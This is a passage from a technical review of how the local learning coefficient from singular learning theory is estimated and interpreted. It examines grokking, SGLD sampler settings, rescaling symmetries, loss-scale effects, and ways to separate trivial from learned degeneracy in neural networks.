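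Idle weights could also affect the stages where the estimate rises. Until about step 900, setting all the position vectors to zero barely changes the language model's loss. These vectors contain 262,144 weights (1,024 positions with 256 components each), nearly a tenth of the model. Once the network starts to use positions in LM2, many of these weights become constrained, and λ should rise for that reason alone. This effect is hard to separate from that of learned structure, because starting to use positions is also a real change in the algorithm.

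### Grokking and the number of working units

Some networks fit their training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improve on it. This is called grokking, and researchers often study it with addition modulo a prime number p. A memorizing solution and a generalizing solution can both have almost zero training loss, so the learning coefficient λ is a natural candidate for explaining why the network ends up at the generalizing one.

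Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, take this approach for networks with one hidden layer of K squaring units and no biases. The input has d = 2p entries, p for each of the two numbers, with a single 1 in each half to mark the number. There are p outputs, one for each possible answer. They prove that if all units are active and in general position, and the network isn't so wide that it can already produce every possible quadratic function, then

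λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

Each unit has d + p weights and one rescaling direction, so the count is the same as for the baseline. For p = 53, each unit adds 158/2 = 79.

This task's data lower the value slightly. Each half of the input always sums to 1, so the inputs span only 2p − 1 dimensions. Each unit therefore has one more flat direction and adds at most 78.5. For 100 units, this reduces the total by 50, entirely because of how the numbers are encoded.

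Idle units make a much larger difference. Cullen and colleagues remark that a special solution may use only K_eff distinct non-zero units, and that K_eff then replaces K in the formula. This is correct for the network that remains after deleting the idle units, but in the full network a unit whose 53 outgoing weights are zero can still contribute as much as 26.5 to λ. Even so, each unit that becomes idle lowers this upper bound on λ by at least 52. If 40 of 100 units become idle, the bound falls from 7,850 to at most 5,770.

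A generalizing solution can also have a lower λ when all its units contribute to the output. Cullen and colleagues note that units satisfying special algebraic relations may span fewer directions than the formula predicts. The Fourier algorithm found in trained networks would be a natural source of such relations, and this degeneracy would be learned. The general formula can't distinguish this case from one where some units don't contribute, since both give a λ below K(d + p − 1)/2.

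Cullen and colleagues also derive separate formulas for λ in two regimes. In the lazy regime, early in training, the hidden weights hardly move and the network fits the data by adjusting its output weights. In the later feature-learning regime, the hidden units have learned a structure that suits the task. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a higher λ to a generalizing region with a lower one, and report that LLC estimates follow the onset of generalization. Their formula for the feature-learning regime depends on the width K as well as on p, so its λ reflects both the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. A difference in λ between the regimes therefore doesn't by itself show that the generalizing algorithm is simpler. We would also need to know how many units each solution uses.

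### LLC estimates before and after grokking

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* directly compares LLC estimates in trained networks. Its author trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible pairs. For each of the 168 networks that grokked, the author estimated the LLC after memorization and again after grokking, and used the change to predict how long grokking took. The relationship had the expected sign but explained little of the variation. A similar experiment on 60 copies of the toy model of superposition was inconclusive, because the slope changed sign when the author changed the method for detecting transitions.

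All 168 networks had the same task and architecture, so the effects of generic symmetries largely cancel between the two estimates. But the paper does not describe counting idle units before and after grokking, so a change in the LLC estimate could come from a new algorithm, from units that stopped contributing, or from both. It also gives no estimates for the 332 networks that did not grok. If the LLC estimate also changed in networks that kept memorizing for just as long, the change would not be specific to generalization.

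A footnote reports the opposite result for two models fitted to a sine-like function. A wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower LLC estimate than a linear model built from Fourier waves that generalized. The author attributes this to the network's many singularities. The paper gives no numbers for this experiment, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier point that λ values from different architectures are not directly comparable.

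### Polynomials and autoencoders

Two other experiments in the same paper show how the data alone can produce a pattern that looks like a property of the model. The first fitted one-variable polynomials, of degrees from 1 to about 1,000, to 500 examples each. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and if the inputs cover an interval, λ is (k + 1)/2. The LLC estimates were lower than this, and lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest interval.

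The paper suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval. This cannot be the reason, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A better explanation is that high powers of small numbers hardly vary. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is below one millionth, so its coefficient can change a lot without noticeably raising the loss. With 500 examples, λ for the training loss is also at most 250, even for a polynomial of degree 1,000, whose nominal value is about 500.

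The second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input had 100 components, but the author generated it from r random numbers, so the inputs spanned r dimensions. The layers had 100, 128, r, 128 and 100 units. The LLC estimate rose almost exactly in proportion to r, with a straight line explaining 99.8 per cent of the variation. The author calls this result peculiar.

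A parameter count alone predicts a linear increase with r. The first layer has 128 units that each read r independent input dimensions, which gives 128r effective weights. The matrices into and out of the compressed layer have 128r weights each, and the last matrix is the same size for every r. So the number of weights that can matter grows by 384 each time r increases by one, before we consider what the network has learned. The design also changes the data and the architecture together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them produced the slope.

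## Can the estimator create or hide degeneracy?

Most of the results in the previous section are LLC estimates, which depend on how the researchers sampled as well as on the loss. A badly chosen sampler setting can make a constrained direction look free, or make a network look less degenerate than it is. Even a perfect sampler measures the loss landscape only down to a certain loss scale, and some degeneracy exists at one scale but not another.

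### From average excess loss to an LLC estimate

Lau and colleagues estimate λ at trained weights w* in four steps.

1. Record the training loss Lₙ(w*).
2. Define a probability distribution over weight settings near w*, the localized tempered posterior. Its density is proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²), where n is the number of examples. The first term favours low loss and the second keeps w close to w*.
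3. Draw weight settings from this distribution by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights by η/2 times the gradient of the log density, estimated on a random batch of data, and then adds random noise of variance η to every weight.
4. Average the loss over the draws and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

If the volume of weight settings with excess loss below K grows as K^λ, the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) · exp(−nβK). Its mean is λ/(nβ), so the formula recovers λ by multiplying the average excess loss by nβ. A solution with many free directions has a small average excess loss because random movement rarely raises its loss much.

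The inverse temperature β sets the loss scale, since the draws typically have an excess loss of about λ/(nβ). Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, which Watanabe's theory justifies for large n. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700. The other settings are the localization strength γ, the step size η, and the number of steps in the chain.

| Setting | Deep linear networks | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
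|---|---|---|
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 1 |
| Step size η | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, smaller for larger networks | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chain length | 10,000 to 50,000 steps | 2,500 to 3,000 steps |
| Draws discarded at the start | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Batch size | 500 | 2,048 |

Too large a step size raises the estimate and hides degeneracy, while too short a chain lowers it and creates degeneracy that isn't there. In one direction with curvature h (the second derivative of the loss), ignoring localization, the gradient removes a fraction a = η·nβ·h/2 of the displacement in each step. After many steps, the direction adds ½/(1 − a/2) to the estimate. This is the correct ½ for tiny a and 1 for a = 1, and the chain diverges for a above 2. If the step is small but the chain has only T steps, the direction adds ½·(1 − exp(−nβ·h·η·T)), which can be far below ½.

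To detect steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues compute how often a standard exact sampler would accept them, and aim for an acceptance rate of 90 to 95 per cent. They advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and caution that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. An estimate can also be negative if the chain reaches a point with lower loss than w*.

### Rescaled weights

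Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves λ unchanged, because it changes the low-loss volume only by a bounded factor. Lau and colleagues note that this argument holds only in the limit of zero tolerance, and that rescaling does change the volume itself.

The sampler has no such protection, because γ and η treat every weight alike. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues write the estimate as a sum over directions, in which a direction with curvature h adds

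½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

A direction therefore counts only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ). With γ = 1 and nβ = 10,000, the threshold is 0.0001.

Suppose a linear unit has two incoming weights, w₁ and w₂, and one outgoing weight, v, and the loss is (vw₁ − 1)² + (vw₂)². There are three weights and one flat direction, so λ = 1. At v = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, both constrained directions have curvatures far above the threshold, so the estimate is about 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing v by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the curvature along w₂, which is 2v², from 2 to 0.000002. That direction then adds only 0.01 to the estimate, so even a perfect sampler would give about 0.51, although λ is still 1.

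In the same example, the other constrained direction now has a curvature of 2 million, so the chain diverges unless the step size η is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that step size, the sampler needs about five billion steps to wander a distance of 1 along w₂.

Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the LLC estimate stayed constant up to sampling error. However, they used a preconditioner, which gives each weight its own step size, and set it by hand from the known rescaling factor. Without it, the required steps would have been prohibitively small. They say that practical applications would have to learn the preconditioner from the data, and that they did not test invariance in general. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), an earlier report of the same test, gives the update with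 the preconditioner applied to both the gradient and the noise. Applied this way, the preconditioner changes how quickly the sampler moves but not the distribution it samples. The localization term still applies equally to all weights, so it can break the invariance even with an ideal preconditioner.

This matters for the ResNet18 experiment, in which Lau and colleagues used one sampler setting for each set of runs and got lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates. If n is the 50,000 training images, a chain of 3,000 steps at η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ fully registers only directions with curvature well above 0.4, although γ alone would allow a threshold of about 0.0002. Batch normalization makes many of ResNet18's weights scale-invariant, and higher learning rates make these weights longer, which lowers their curvature. Some of the difference in LLC estimates could therefore come from weight length.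 Measuring the weight norms, or repeating the estimates after rescaling all networks to the same norms, would show how much.

### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the best available test because Aoyagi has derived their λ exactly. Lau and colleagues generated about 550 of them, with 2 to 40 hidden layers and from about a thousand to 100 million weights. On average, half of the weight matrices had a randomly reduced rank. The LLC estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, whether the researchers started from the true solution or one found by ordinary training. Some chains diverged, and the researchers had to retune the settings for each network size.

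One limit of the test is that Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the smallest value among all solutions, while the estimates are local to one solution. Lau and colleagues did not expect the local λ to differ much between solutions, but said they did not know. In Muta and Imaizumi's reduced-rank example, it differs by 3.5 between two solutions that compute the same map. Hitchcock and Hoogland solved this problem with a benchmark that generates solutions of different degeneracy within one architecture, each with a known local λ. They compared five samplers, and the most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step size by the recent size of its gradients. This automates the preconditioning that Lau and colleagues had set by hand.

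The other limit is that deep linear networks have no activation functions. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But both samplers used the same β and γ, and nobody knows the true λ for this network. Furman and Lau say the accuracy of estimates on nonlinear networks can't be checked until mathematicians derive more exact values. The sampler can also fail when λ is known, as it did for Chun's single linear layer with 10 outputs.

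Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for N above 1 its gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. Existing proofs that SGLD converges do not cover such losses, and other proofs show that the version without random batches can diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling in practice as an unexplained empirical fact.

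### Degeneracy at a fixed loss scale

Suppose the sampler is perfect. It still works at a finite loss scale of roughly 1/(nβ), and the degeneracy at that scale can differ from the limit that defines λ. Bushnaq and colleagues define the learning coefficient at a loss scale ε as

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

This is the slope of the volume curve at ε, and it approaches λ as ε goes to zero. Their example has one weight w and the loss

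L = c²w² + w⁴

where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the interval has length 2ε^(1/2)/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. Solving for the exact interval gives

λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

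For c = 0.1, the change happens around ε = c⁴ = 0.0001.

| Loss scale ε | Low-loss interval reaches to w = | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

Bushnaq and colleagues give the threshold as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56 here. But λ(ε) is still 0.252 at that loss, so the printed threshold must be a mistake. Using it, one would expect the quadratic term to become visible at a much coarser scale than it does.

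For the same loss, the estimate rises with the amount of data. With β = 1/log n, c = 0.1 and no localization, exact sampling gives about 0.27 for 1,000 examples, 0.36 for 100,000 and 0.49 for 10 million. Because the sampling is exact, these differences are not sampling error. The weight behaves like a quartic direction when there are 1,000 examples and like an ordinary constrained one when there are 10 million.

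The effects of near-symmetries and dormant units also depend on the loss scale. At scales well above the loss increase from deleting a dormant unit, the unit looks idle, and an LLC estimate can fall below the exact λ. The small constant in a normalization layer breaks scale invariance only at scales too fine to affect any realistic estimate. The apparent rank of a head with one very weak comparison also depends on the loss scale ε.

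λ(ε) converges especially slowly at crossings. For the loss a²b² with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2, but because of the logarithm in the volume, λ(ε) is only 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses this loss and u² to check a sampler at a fixed inverse temperature of 10,000. It treats the localization radius as an index of scale, a choice that determines what the probe measures.

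Bushnaq and colleagues see the dependence on scale as useful because a coarse enough ε filters out noise in the trained network that nobody wants to interpret. They define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε), computed from their output-based loss. They leave the choice of ε open, but suggest that for models trained from different random seeds it could be about the size of the variation between seeds. The fixed localization region breaks invariance to rescaling. A fixed ε alone does not, because constant factors in the volume do not change the slope.

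### No plateau in a billion-weight model

If a network had a clear gap between constrained and free directions, the estimate would stay nearly the same over a wide range of scales. Ji and colleagues looked for such a plateau in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, while it predicted closing brackets. They computed the curvatures for each of its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and evaluated the formula above at many values of nβ/γ.

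They found no plateau in the estimates. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in nβ/γ multiplied the typical component's estimate by about four, and beyond that the factor rose to 6.7 and then 8.4. The curvatures were of all sizes, so each increase in nβ/γ brought more directions into the count. An LLC estimate for such a component can be interpreted only alongside the settings used to compute it.

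Ji and colleagues also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times the typical size of the weights in its matrix, which changed the model's predictions. When they localized the sampler strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the sampled distribution reflected only the localization term. They therefore restricted their own draws to a region where the predictions barely change. In that region, the part of the loss beyond the quadratic approximation contributed only about 0.03 per cent of the estimate for the typical component, so the estimate was almost entirely a count of curvatures. They measured displacements relative to the typical weight in each matrix, which removes the effect of rescaling a whole matrix but not the effect of rescaling a single unit.

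Cullen and colleagues saw a similar dependence in a much smaller network. They kept one trained model and varied only the sampler, and the LLC estimate changed linearly with log γ at several step sizes. They consider this consistent with theory, since weaker localization lets the sampler explore more volume. But if the sampler had reached the limit that defines λ, the estimate would be the same for every γ that is small compared with the curvature of the loss.

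Comparing estimates made under identical settings is safer than relying on absolute values, and most published results are such comparisons. They still depend on the networks having weights of similar scale and on the networks' ranking not reversing at another ε. Reporting the estimate at several values of β and γ would test whether the ranking reverses.

### Do exact singularities describe real networks?

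In the online post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of settings. He accepts that singular learning theory gives the right answer for a fixed network as the number of training samples n goes to infinity, but he doubts that real networks are ever near that limit.

The theory requires the loss to be exactly degenerate with infinite data, and almost any small imperfection destroys this degeneracy. For instance, when a network approximates a smooth function with a few activation functions, the approximation error can add a tiny quadratic term to a quartic direction, as in the example with c. In the strict limit, Vaintrob expects most networks to look regular apart from some symmetries of the architecture. Networks also have very many weights, so the theory's errors at finite n can be huge. In the worst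 case, the required number of examples grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

One of Vaintrob's examples is a two-matrix linear network that learns a target matrix whose singular values (the strengths of its independent components) follow a power law, with the i-th equal to i^(−α). He reports that α is around 0.3 to 0.5 for weight matrices in practice. By the rough rule that a component of strength s becomes detectable after about 1/s² examples, a learner with α = 0.5 detects 100 components from 100 examples and 1,000 from 1,000. The apparent rank rises with the number of examples n, so no fixed λ applies over any range of n until the components run out. He states that treating the small singular values as zero gives the wrong free energy even to first order, but he leaves out most of the mathematics.

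His other example is modular addition with squared loss. He cites an analysis that treats each hidden unit's weights as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Experiments confirmed its predictions of the free energy and the LLC estimate. The leading term comes from the number of units and the shape of the distribution, not from a singularity, and unlike λ, it can be irrational.

Ji and colleagues measured curvatures of all sizes, as one would expect if real networks had no clean separation between free and constrained directions. This supports the part of this objection about missing gaps. But the measurements cover one model and one artificial task, and a smooth spectrum at the scales examined does not rule out exact degeneracy at smaller scales.

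The objection also affects learned degeneracy more than trivial degeneracy. Generic symmetries remain even when the fit is imperfect, and a clearly dead unit with bounded inputs stays dead after small changes to the weights or the data. But low rank and Fourier structure are usually approximate in trained networks. In the strict limit of infinite data, much of the learned degeneracy could therefore vanish while the best-known trivial kinds remain. If Vaintrob is right, the evidence for learned structure comes from estimates at finite scales.

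He would describe the LLC estimate as a heat capacity, which in physics measures how much energy a system absorbs as its temperature rises. He still praises experiments that relate the estimate to what networks learn. He considers their findings good results about the statistical physics of learning that don't depend on singularities.

### Estimating the volume directly

One can also estimate the volume directly, without λ. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and move in a random direction in weight space until its predictions differ from the original ones by a chosen KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between predicted probabilities. They raise the distance travelled to the power of the number of weights, N, and average the result over directions to estimate the volume.

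The average is correct in principle but almost useless in practice, because a random sample misses the rare flattest directions, which contain nearly all the volume. With a million weights, a direction in which the limit is 1 per cent further away counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose say that the naive estimate is very likely millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by using gradient statistics that optimizers such as Adam already store to sample flatter directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Since the method very rarely overestimates by much, they can treat a larger result as more accurate.

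For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network this similar from the initial random distribution is 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that the volume shrinks as language models train, and that overfit networks have smaller volumes than networks that generalize well. The shrinking volume is consistent with the general rise in LLC estimates during training.

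Sampling and volume estimation tend to err in opposite directions. A sampling chain that is too short underestimates λ and makes the network look more degenerate than it is, while a volume estimate that misses flat directions makes it look less degenerate. The volume method needs no long chains and works far from a minimum. In principle, volumes at two cutoffs would give λ(ε) as a slope if their very large errors cancelled.

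Trivial degeneracy affects the volume at least as strongly. In the digit images that Scherlis and Belrose used, some pixels are never active, so the weights on those pixels can take any value and the volume is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each region by its probability under the random initial distribution, which keeps the result finite but makes it depend on the size of the weights. Rescaling also changes the ordinary volume. In the network with 320 parameters, a unit has 11 incoming and 5 outgoing parameters, so doubling the incoming ones and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2⁶ = 64, although the function and λ stay the same.

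## How can trivial and learned degeneracy be separated in a measurement?

Suppose two trained copies of the 320-parameter network have the same loss, and we know λ exactly for each. Network A has λ = 120 and four dead units, while network B has λ = 135 and no dead units. A looks simpler, and other things being equal, a Bayesian learner's odds in its favour grow as n¹⁵. To find out whether the difference in λ reflects what the networks have learned, we have to remove the other causes of degeneracy or make sure they affect both networks equally.

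### Subtracting a computed baseline

One option is to interpret only the gap between λ and the baseline. Graziani's theorem for polynomial networks explains what such a gap means. Let k be the rank, at typical weights, of the Jacobian of the network's outputs on a given set of inputs. For almost every function that the network can represent on those inputs, λ is k/2, so a lower value means that the function is exceptional.

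You can find k numerically by choosing random weights, tabulating how much each output on each input changes with each weight, and counting the linearly independent columns of the table. For the network with 320 parameters and varied inputs, k is 300, which gives the usual baseline of 150. If the tenth input is always zero, the 20 weights attached to it have no effect, so k is 280 and the baseline is 140. A baseline computed on the actual inputs therefore accounts for some of the degeneracy from the data as well as the generic symmetries. Random ReLU units can be dead by chance, so repeating the count for several random draws and keeping the highest is safer. For a model with millions of weights, the table is too large, so researchers have to rely on formulas for the individual symmetries.

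With varied inputs, A is 30 below the baseline and B is 15 below. The four dead units account for all of the degeneracy in A, but the size of a gap doesn't show where the degeneracy comes from.

### Pruning units and measuring again

Exactly dead or duplicate units are easy to remove without changing the network's outputs on the data. A unit can be deleted if it outputs zero on all inputs or if all its outgoing weights are zero. Units whose incoming weights are positive multiples of each other can be merged by rescaling them to the same incoming weights and adding their outgoing weights. λ and the baseline are then computed for the smaller network.

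| Change to the network | Change in λ | Change in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a dead unit | 0 | −7.5 |
| Delete a live unit with zero outgoing weights | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Merge two duplicates (outgoing weights not proportional) | −5 | −7.5 |

After pruning, A has 16 units, and its λ equals its baseline of 120, so it shows no further degeneracy. B still has 20 units, and its λ is 15 below its baseline of 150, so if either network has a special internal structure, it is B.

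Pruning doesn't make A's λ higher than B's. A still needs fewer bits to specify, because it performs the task with 16 units and B uses 20. This difference in size is real, but it gives no information about how the units work together.

Trained networks are harder to prune because their redundancy is rarely exact. Zhang and colleagues, for example, retrained their digit classifier after merging its near-duplicate units. Retraining can move a network to a different solution, where λ no longer describes the original network. Pruning also misses redundancy spread over many units, where Matveev and colleagues found most of the surplus in their trained networks. Neither group compared λ before and after pruning.

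### Comparing like with like

Comparing two networks with the same architecture and dataset usually cancels the degeneracy from generic symmetries and from inputs that span too few dimensions. Most published comparisons of LLC estimates are of this kind, but they don't cancel the degeneracy from dead units or differences in rank. In the toy model that Chen and colleagues studied, for example, a dead output accounts for the whole LLC gap between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

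Training A and B on the same data can rule out some explanations for B's gap of 15. If the tenth input were always zero, each of A's 16 working units would lose one constrained direction, and A's λ could be at most 16 × 7 = 112. A's λ is 120, so all ten inputs must vary in A's data. If B was trained on the same data, an input that never varies can't explain its gap.

### Dividing out the symmetries

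Dividing out a symmetry means treating all the weight settings on one orbit as a single point. Dong and Cheng do this for networks with one hidden layer. They split every small change of the weights into a part along the orbit, which doesn't affect the function, and a part that does, and they measure curvature only for the second part. In the earlier example with the loss (vw − 6)², this leaves only the coordinate z = vw. The second derivative with respect to z is 2 at every solution, whereas the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalue changed along the curve.

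Dividing out a symmetry doesn't change λ, but it changes the baseline we compare λ with. The network with 320 parameters has 300 coordinates left after we divide out the rescalings, so its nominal value falls from 160 to 150. If λ is below 150, the shortfall must have another cause.

The degeneracy we measure depends on how much redundancy we divide out first. Consider a network with 10 inputs, one output and 20 hidden units that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Its output is Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)², so it depends only on the symmetric matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, which has 55 independent entries. The network has 220 weights. If we divide out only the 20 rescalings, 200 coordinates remain, and at least 145 directions are still flat. Dong and Cheng use Q as the coordinate in their quadratic model, which removes all the redundancy. But this also removes information about how the 20 units divide up the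 computation, so it would hide learned degeneracy as well as trivial degeneracy.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the sum of the curvatures of the training loss after dividing out the symmetries. Unlike λ, it depends on the sizes of the curvatures and on how distances are measured in the reduced space. It applies only to networks that fit every training example exactly. Miyagawa proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a solution, in a sense the paper defines, the quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. A ReLU network with 10 hidden units, trained on 25 examples from a teacher with 4 units, satisfied this bound for all 11 stable combinations of B and η.

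Dividing out the rescalings still leaves some degeneracy in this small network. The network has 4 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, so each unit has 5 weights and there are 50 in total. Dividing out one rescaling per unit leaves 40 coordinates, but 25 examples with one output each can constrain at most 25 of them to first order. At least 15 directions are still free, because of the size of the dataset and the spare units. For the stability test, Miyagawa excluded directions with almost no effect on the outputs.

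A simpler alternative is to choose one standard member of each orbit. Miyagawa (2026), in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent*, rescales each ReLU unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. In a classifier with two such units, the lengths still agree to within 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ after 2,000 epochs of training.

Balancing the weights this way before estimating the LLC would remove the effect of rescaling on the sampler. In the previous section's example of a rescaled linear unit, balancing would restore v = 1 and w₁ = 1, so the copy would give the same estimate as the original. The method fails for a unit with zero outgoing weights, because no rescaling can make the two lengths equal.

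Attention needs a larger correction, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the query and key matrices without changing the output. In *Hide & seek* (2025), da Silva, Dangel and Oore argue that transformer symmetries obscure sharpness, a measure of the loss's curvature, and that Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, can be used to recover it. Varadarajan and colleagues propose accounting for the query-key symmetry before estimating the LLC, but their results on this are theoretical.

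### Weight-refined and data-refined coefficients

The methods so far produce one number for a whole network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead measure λ for one part of a network, on a dataset of their choice. They divide the weights into a part V, such as one attention head, and the rest, which they freeze. Let q′ be any data distribution, not necessarily the one used in training. If vol(t) is the volume of settings of V near the trained one whose loss on q′ differs from the trained value by less than t, the refined coefficient is

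λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

The refined local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined for a chosen set of weights V and a data distribution q′. It is called weight-refined when q′ is the training distribution, and data-refined when V contains all the weights and q′ is a different distribution. To estimate it, the sampler moves only the weights in V and uses examples from q′.

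Freezing weights changes which directions are flat. In the network with 320 parameters, the 220 incoming weights and biases have a refined coefficient of 110 if we freeze the outgoing weights, and the 100 outgoing weights have one of 50 if we freeze the incoming ones. These add up to 160, but λ for the whole network is 150, because each of the 20 rescalings changes both sets of weights and so isn't possible when either set is frozen.

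The same effect helps to locate degeneracy. Suppose V contains the 16 parameters of one unit:

| State of the unit | Refined coefficient |
|---|---|
| Working | 7.5 |
| Dead | 0 |
| Live, with zero outgoing weights | 2.5 |
| Duplicate of another unit | 7.5 |

A dead unit measured alone can be told apart from a working unit, but a duplicate can't, because its partner's weights are frozen and can't compensate. If V contains both duplicates, the coefficient is 12.5, compared with 15 for two distinct units. So if the coefficients of the single units add up to more than λ for the whole network, some degeneracy must involve several units together.

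Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Its 16 attention heads, 8 per layer, all have the same shape and act on 256-component vectors, so the generic symmetries cancel when heads are compared, as long as their matrices have full rank.

The researchers first identified what each head does without using λ, by replacing its output with its average and finding the tokens whose predictions worsened most. They found two heads that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token, two induction heads that continue repeated patterns, and eleven heads that predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. They then estimated each head's weight-refined LLC throughout training and used a standard algorithm to group the resulting curves by shape, and the groups matched the types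 of head.

At the end of training, second-layer heads that followed a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated pattern or closing a bracket, had lower LLC estimates than heads that had memorized more multigrams. This is some of the best evidence that LLC estimates reflect learned structure, because the heads belong to the same network, have the same shape and were trained on the same data.

But a low estimate could also mean that the loss depends little on a head, whatever its algorithm. Wang and colleagues found that the final estimates put the heads in nearly the same order as a simple ablation score, which is the rise in loss when a head's output is replaced with its output on a different input. The sums of the Hessian eigenvalues gave a similar order. With their sampler settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), a direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above 200/30, or about 7. A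 head with a strong influence on the loss will have more such directions, even if its algorithm is simple. This doesn't disprove the link to complexity, but an experiment that keeps the ablation score fixed would test it better. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates but not their size, and they put more weight on the shapes of the curves than on the final values.

### Changing the data

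Data refinement provides a sharper test because it changes the data while the weights stay the same. On computer code, which is full of repeated names and syntax, the estimates rose for induction heads and fell for heads that had learned multigrams from ordinary prose, as Wang and colleagues had expected. The two induction heads had almost equal estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Ablation confirmed that this head was more involved in patterns with punctuation and special characters. Generic symmetries and matrix ranks don't depend on the data, so they can't explain why the two heads' estimates differed on code.

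The method also offers a partial explanation for the otherwise unexplained fall in the LLC estimate during stage LM3. Wang and colleagues used a trained one-layer transformer to supply the correct answers, so that the loss measured only how well the larger model reproduced simple multigrams. During LM3, the LLC estimates on this loss began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for second-layer heads. They concluded that the first-layer heads were forgetting some simple multigrams and starting to support second-layer heads.

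One first-layer head, for example, helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it helped to match brackets. In a test on nested brackets, the researchers fed one second-layer head the inputs it would have received if the first-layer multigram heads were switched off, and the loss rose. So at least part of the fall in LM3 may reflect a reorganization of the algorithm rather than idle weights. Neither this reorganization nor the induction circuit can explain the fall in the one-layer model.

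Differences in level between datasets are much less informative. On most kinds of text, including scientific abstracts and foreign languages, the LLC estimate for the whole model followed roughly the same curve over training, but the curve was shifted up or down. The estimate was highest for mathematics abstracts, followed by computer science, physics and economics. All these values were measured on the same weights, so the differences between them come from the data.

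Changing the data can be a problem because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss. Trained weights are usually close to a minimum of the training loss, but they may be far from a minimum of the loss on other data. Wang and colleagues list not being at a minimum as a limitation even for the training data, because they also took estimates in the middle of training.

### The behavioural loss

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss. If f_w(x) is the output of the network with weights w, and w* is the trained setting, the behavioural loss is

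L_B(w) = average over x of |f_w(x) − f_w*(x)|²

L_B measures how much the outputs change, not how good they are. For language models, the paper suggests using the KL divergence between predictions instead of the squared difference. Since L_B is zero at w* and never negative, w* is always a minimum, even if training has not finished.

The behavioural loss also distinguishes between different functions that have the same training loss. Suppose a normalization layer forces a network's two outputs to be (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ, while the correct outputs are always (0, 0). The training loss is 1 for every θ, so θ is a flat direction and the training loss has λ = 0. But different angles give different outputs. The behavioural loss rises quadratically as θ moves away from its trained value, so it has λ = 1/2.

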